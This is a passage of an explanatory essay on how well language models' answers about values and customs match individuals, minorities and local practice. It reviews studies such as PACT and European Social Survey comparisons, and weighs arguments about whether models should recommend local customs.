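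Such figures are compatible with both real differences between countries and a great deal of overlap between people. Suppose countries account for 20% of the variation in a value, and set the total variance to 1. National averages then have a standard deviation of √0.2, or 0.45, and scores within a country have a standard deviation of √0.8, or 0.89. If one country is a standard deviation above the average country and another is a standard deviation below it, their averages differ by 0.89. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower-scoring country would still outscore one from the higher-scoring country about 24% of the time.

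The meta-analysis is only a rough guide to individuals, because Taras and colleagues used sample averages. Their figure for variation within countries includes differences in study methods but omits differences between people in the same sample. In Hofstede's original survey, country accounted for 4.2% of the variation in individual answers, though noise in answers to single questions lowers that percentage.

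Some other groupings predicted values better than country did. Seven occupational categories accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They don't extend this to food, language or traditions, and say country may be the best grouping for customs. Country may therefore predict what a host does with a present better than how individualistic the host is, but the meta-analysis has no data on customs.

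### Which Europeans do models match worst?

Most studies compare models with national averages, which can't show who within a country gets a poor match. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey, from 29 European countries and Israel. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, answered questions in English about topics such as trust, climate change, gay rights and personal values. The prompts named no country, so the study concerns the models' default answers.

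The researchers asked each question 20 times and took the model's most frequent answer. Near misses earned partial credit, as in AlKhamissi and colleagues' soft score. On a five-option question, each step between the model's answer and the person's lowered the score by 0.2. Average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

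The models better matched people who were more educated, had higher incomes or were less religious. Match scores differed by 0.039 between the people most and least comfortable with their household income. Muslims scored 0.035 below average, the largest shortfall of any social group, and 0.051 below Protestants. The widest gap between two countries was 0.090, for Sweden and Bulgaria, which is nearly half a step on a five-option question.

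Ethnicity made less difference. People who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below average, a twentieth of a step. People with a non-Western immigrant background also scored slightly below average. These gaps are unadjusted, so they may partly reflect income or religion. The survey category combines very different minorities, so the average could hide a group that models represent badly.

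Little other evidence compares ethnic minorities with national majorities. The Singapore results are similar, with models matching Eurasians less well than larger groups. Both studies measured values and opinions, so neither shows whether models can correctly describe what people from a minority do in everyday situations, such as at a birthday party.

In the European data, country alone still explained about as much of the variation in individuals' scores as 15 personal traits combined, including education, income, religion and occupation. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social mix, the differences between countries hardly shrank. Country and traits together explained between 28% and 43% of the variation, depending on the model, so most of the variation in how well a model's answers suited different people remained unexplained.

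The choice of questions also affected the result. For most of the models, country explained much less when the researchers used only 21 questions about basic personal values. This may help explain a long dispute described in the study. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski, Welzel and two co-authors argued in 2021 that nations shape values more than demographic differences within a country do. Opinions on political subjects may depend more on a country's media and politics than basic values do.

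### Speaking for a group

A developer could account for these differences by telling the model more about the user, such as their ethnic group, age or religion. But the model may then answer as an outsider imagines the group would. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 people and 16 American identities, including Black women, non-binary people, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023 gave open-ended answers as members of each group.

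When asked what life in America is like for the group, the models often gave answers that were closer to the imitations than to the group's own answers. This was true in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models on six measures of similarity) for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect didn't appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to their answers.

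Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which rarely identifies its authors. A passage that mentions a blind person is often by a sighted person. The same problem could affect an ethnic group that outsiders write about more than its own members do, although the study didn't test groups outside the United States.

The models also made members of each group sound too much alike. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, as if all non-binary people used the same ones. One participant, however, explained that he used both "he" and "they". *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that models similarly understated how much people's well-being varies, although they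 largely preserved its socioeconomic pattern.

Llama's answers lost variety after instruction tuning, which suggests that post-training is a more likely cause of flattening than pretraining. Wang and colleagues blame pretraining, which they say rewards the most likely text. This is doubtful because if 60% of similar passages continue one way and 40% another, a model gets the best pretraining score by predicting exactly that split.

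Simple remedies helped only partly. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre in place of "a Black man" usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers more varied, but they became incoherent before they were as varied in meaning as people's answers.

### When someone doesn't want to follow the custom

Even when a model has information about both a local custom and a person's wishes, its answer may have to favor one over the other. *Whose Norms?* tests this with PACT, a collection of scenes in which the two conflict. In one example on the project's website, a guest in Japan would prefer to keep their shoes on in a host's home. In another, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, although guests there often wait for the host.

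The researchers took the customs from NormAd and from CultureAtlas, a collection based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote a preference that conflicts with each one. Four people checked a sample of 200 scenes and judged 96% of the preferences plausible. Combining the scenes with people of different ages, genders and countries produced 318,720 versions. In each, the model decides whether the person should follow the custom or the preference, and neither answer counts as correct.

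The table shows how often six models allowed the preference.

| Model | CultureAtlas scenes | NormAd scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28% | 28% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13% | 8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 1% |

The same person could therefore get opposite advice from different models. The exact percentages are less certain, since Llama allowed the preference 74% to 78% of the time in an experiment that varied how much the prompt revealed about age and gender. Larger versions of the five open models didn't consistently allow the preference more often. Llama's rate fell slightly at 70 billion weights, and Mistral's stayed below 2% at 24 billion.

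When one person in a scene wanted to depart from the custom, the larger models allowed it only 1.9% of the time if the other person favoured the custom, and 26.2% of the time if both wanted to depart from it. So these models usually recommended the custom even when neither person wanted to follow it. In one scene, a couple in China would rather plan their wedding privately than include their families. DeepSeek always supported them, while Mistral and OLMo never did.

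The models also seemed to give little weight to how much the preference mattered to the person. They allowed 23.5% of strong preferences, such as those about health, safety or privacy, and 24.4% of minor ones, such as choosing the faster option. (The researchers sorted preferences by keywords, so these categories are rough.)

Models were more likely to allow personal preferences over custom in Western and Latin American countries than in the Middle East or South Asia. Llama did so most for Australia and least for Bangladesh. Some of this may reflect the customs tested, because a scene about religious dress leaves less room for convenience than one about tipping. But it could also mean that a Bangladeshi who dislikes a custom gets less support from the models than an Australian would.

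### What people would do and what they think others expect

To see how people handle such conflicts, the researchers recruited 200 participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each of 63 scenes, they asked participants to choose between the custom and the preference twice, once for what they would do themselves and once for what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The table shows how often participants chose the preference.

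| Participants' country | What I would do | What most people would find appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |

Brazilians were more willing to depart from a custom than they thought others would approve of, while South Africans and Americans held themselves to customs more strictly than they thought others required. The differences are modest, and they combine participants' judgements about their own and foreign countries, so they don't describe Brazilian or American customs specifically.

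In scenes set in their own country, people chose the custom 66% of the time when asked what they would do and 69% of the time when asked what was appropriate. They also agreed with each other less than when they judged other countries (about 80% compared with 88% to 91%), possibly because people know the exceptions to their own customs but treat foreign ones as fixed rules. A model that always recommended the custom would contradict about a third of the choices people said they would make in their own country.

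A single correct answer can be misleading when what most people would do differs from what they believe others expect. In one Brazilian scenario, a host offers coffee late in the day to a guest who would rather avoid the caffeine. Only 20% of Brazilian participants said they would accept the coffee, but 80% said that most people would consider accepting appropriate. A test based on a guide to Brazilian hospitality would probably treat accepting as correct and mark the majority's own choice as wrong.

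This result probably comes from only a few people, and the scene includes a reason to refuse, so it doesn't show how often Brazilians turn down coffee in general. Still, the contrast resembles what the 1972 study of landlords and unmarried couples found.

With no identity assigned, models chose the preference in 32.6% of answers about what they would do and 15.3% of answers about what is appropriate. This 17-point gap is larger than that of any country in the study. The models were also poor at identifying the scenes that divide people, as the correlation between their uncertainty and people's disagreement was at most 0.24.

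In some everyday scenes, the models' answers were much stricter than the participants'. About 73% of participants would stay seated for comfort on an Argentine bus rather than offer someone their seat, but none of the models' answers allowed it. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate disagreement, so the cases aren't typical. Part of the difference may come from the question format. OLMo's answers followed the custom 42% of the time when that option was listed first and 88% when it was listed second. Having only two options also rules out compromises that real conversations allow, such as accepting coffee but drinking very little of it.

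### Should models match local practice?

The simplest argument for matching local practice is that it makes advice more useful. A host in Jakarta who follows American advice may embarrass a guest without realizing there was a choice to make. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about language, since people should find it easier to communicate with a system that adapts to them. It also warns that users may adapt to the model's averaged style and lose some of their linguistic diversity. A critic of cultural alignment could add that useful advice depends on what the user wants, and a national custom is weak evidence of that if many people would not follow it.

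Another argument is that people have reasons for their customs, so a model that treats those customs as deviations from an American or Nordic norm is disrespectful. The best reply is that respect is owed to people, who often disagree about their group's customs. In an example Wang and colleagues give from the history of disability, relatives and carers who spoke for autistic people sometimes pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. A model meant to represent "Indonesian culture" could similarly repeat the views of whoever writes most about it.

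Fairness is probably the strongest argument for alignment. If a model's default answers suit educated, well-off Swedes, then poorer Bulgarians get worse service from the same product. Wightman and colleagues warn that this could reinforce the values of people who are already privileged. They also warn that a profile of a country's majority leaves out minority views. In the invented example of the two ethnic groups, aligning the model with the national majority would give the smaller group advice that suits only 15% of its members. Supporters of alignment can reply that an imperfect local answer still serves more people than a foreign one, and that better data on minorities would improve it.

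Better data would only partly answer the charge of stereotyping. A model that assumes a user wants to follow the custom because they live in Jakarta treats them as an example of a group, even when the guess is right. The communication scholar Brenda Dervin, whom Wightman and colleagues cite, argued in 1989 that researchers invent the categories they sort people into, and suggested starting from a person's situation. Defenders of alignment reasonably reply that a model that ignores the country still relies on the assumptions in its default profile, which the user is less likely to notice.

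The most serious objection to recommending the typical local choice is that some customs harm people who are expected to follow them. If a young woman asks whether to marry the man her parents have chosen, and the model recommends what most local families would expect, it adds to the pressure on her while seeming impartial. *Whose Norms?* warns that a model may reinforce conformity if it gives too much weight to custom, and may ignore people's obligations to each other if it gives too much weight to personal preference.

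Someone who favours alignment could answer that without it, a few companies decide which of the world's customs are acceptable, and that the woman, not the company, would live with the consequences of defying her family. These are good reasons for a model not to urge her to refuse, but weaker reasons for it to recommend the marriage, because people who oppose a custom often belong to the group themselves. A model that takes her objections seriously isn't necessarily imposing foreign values.

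### Predicting a custom and recommending it

Much of this disagreement is about what a model should recommend. On either view, there is a strong case for accurate prediction, because the young woman needs to know how her parents and neighbours are likely to react, especially if she intends to refuse. A model that played down the custom to avoid endorsing it would leave her less prepared. But even a perfect prediction of their reaction doesn't settle what she should do.

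A custom also matters less when the people involved have said they want something else. If the guest in Jakarta asks the host to open the present, the custom is a poor reason to refuse. When the model has no information about the people, it can describe what hosts usually do, add that a close friend may not mind, and leave the choice to the user.

Describing a custom can reinforce it, however, because social norms depend partly on what people believe others expect. If a model told every guest in Brazil that people consider it appropriate to accept coffee, without mentioning that many guests would rather decline, it could help sustain an expectation that few of them want to meet. Reporting both what people do and what they think others expect would reduce this risk, but for most customs nobody has measured both.
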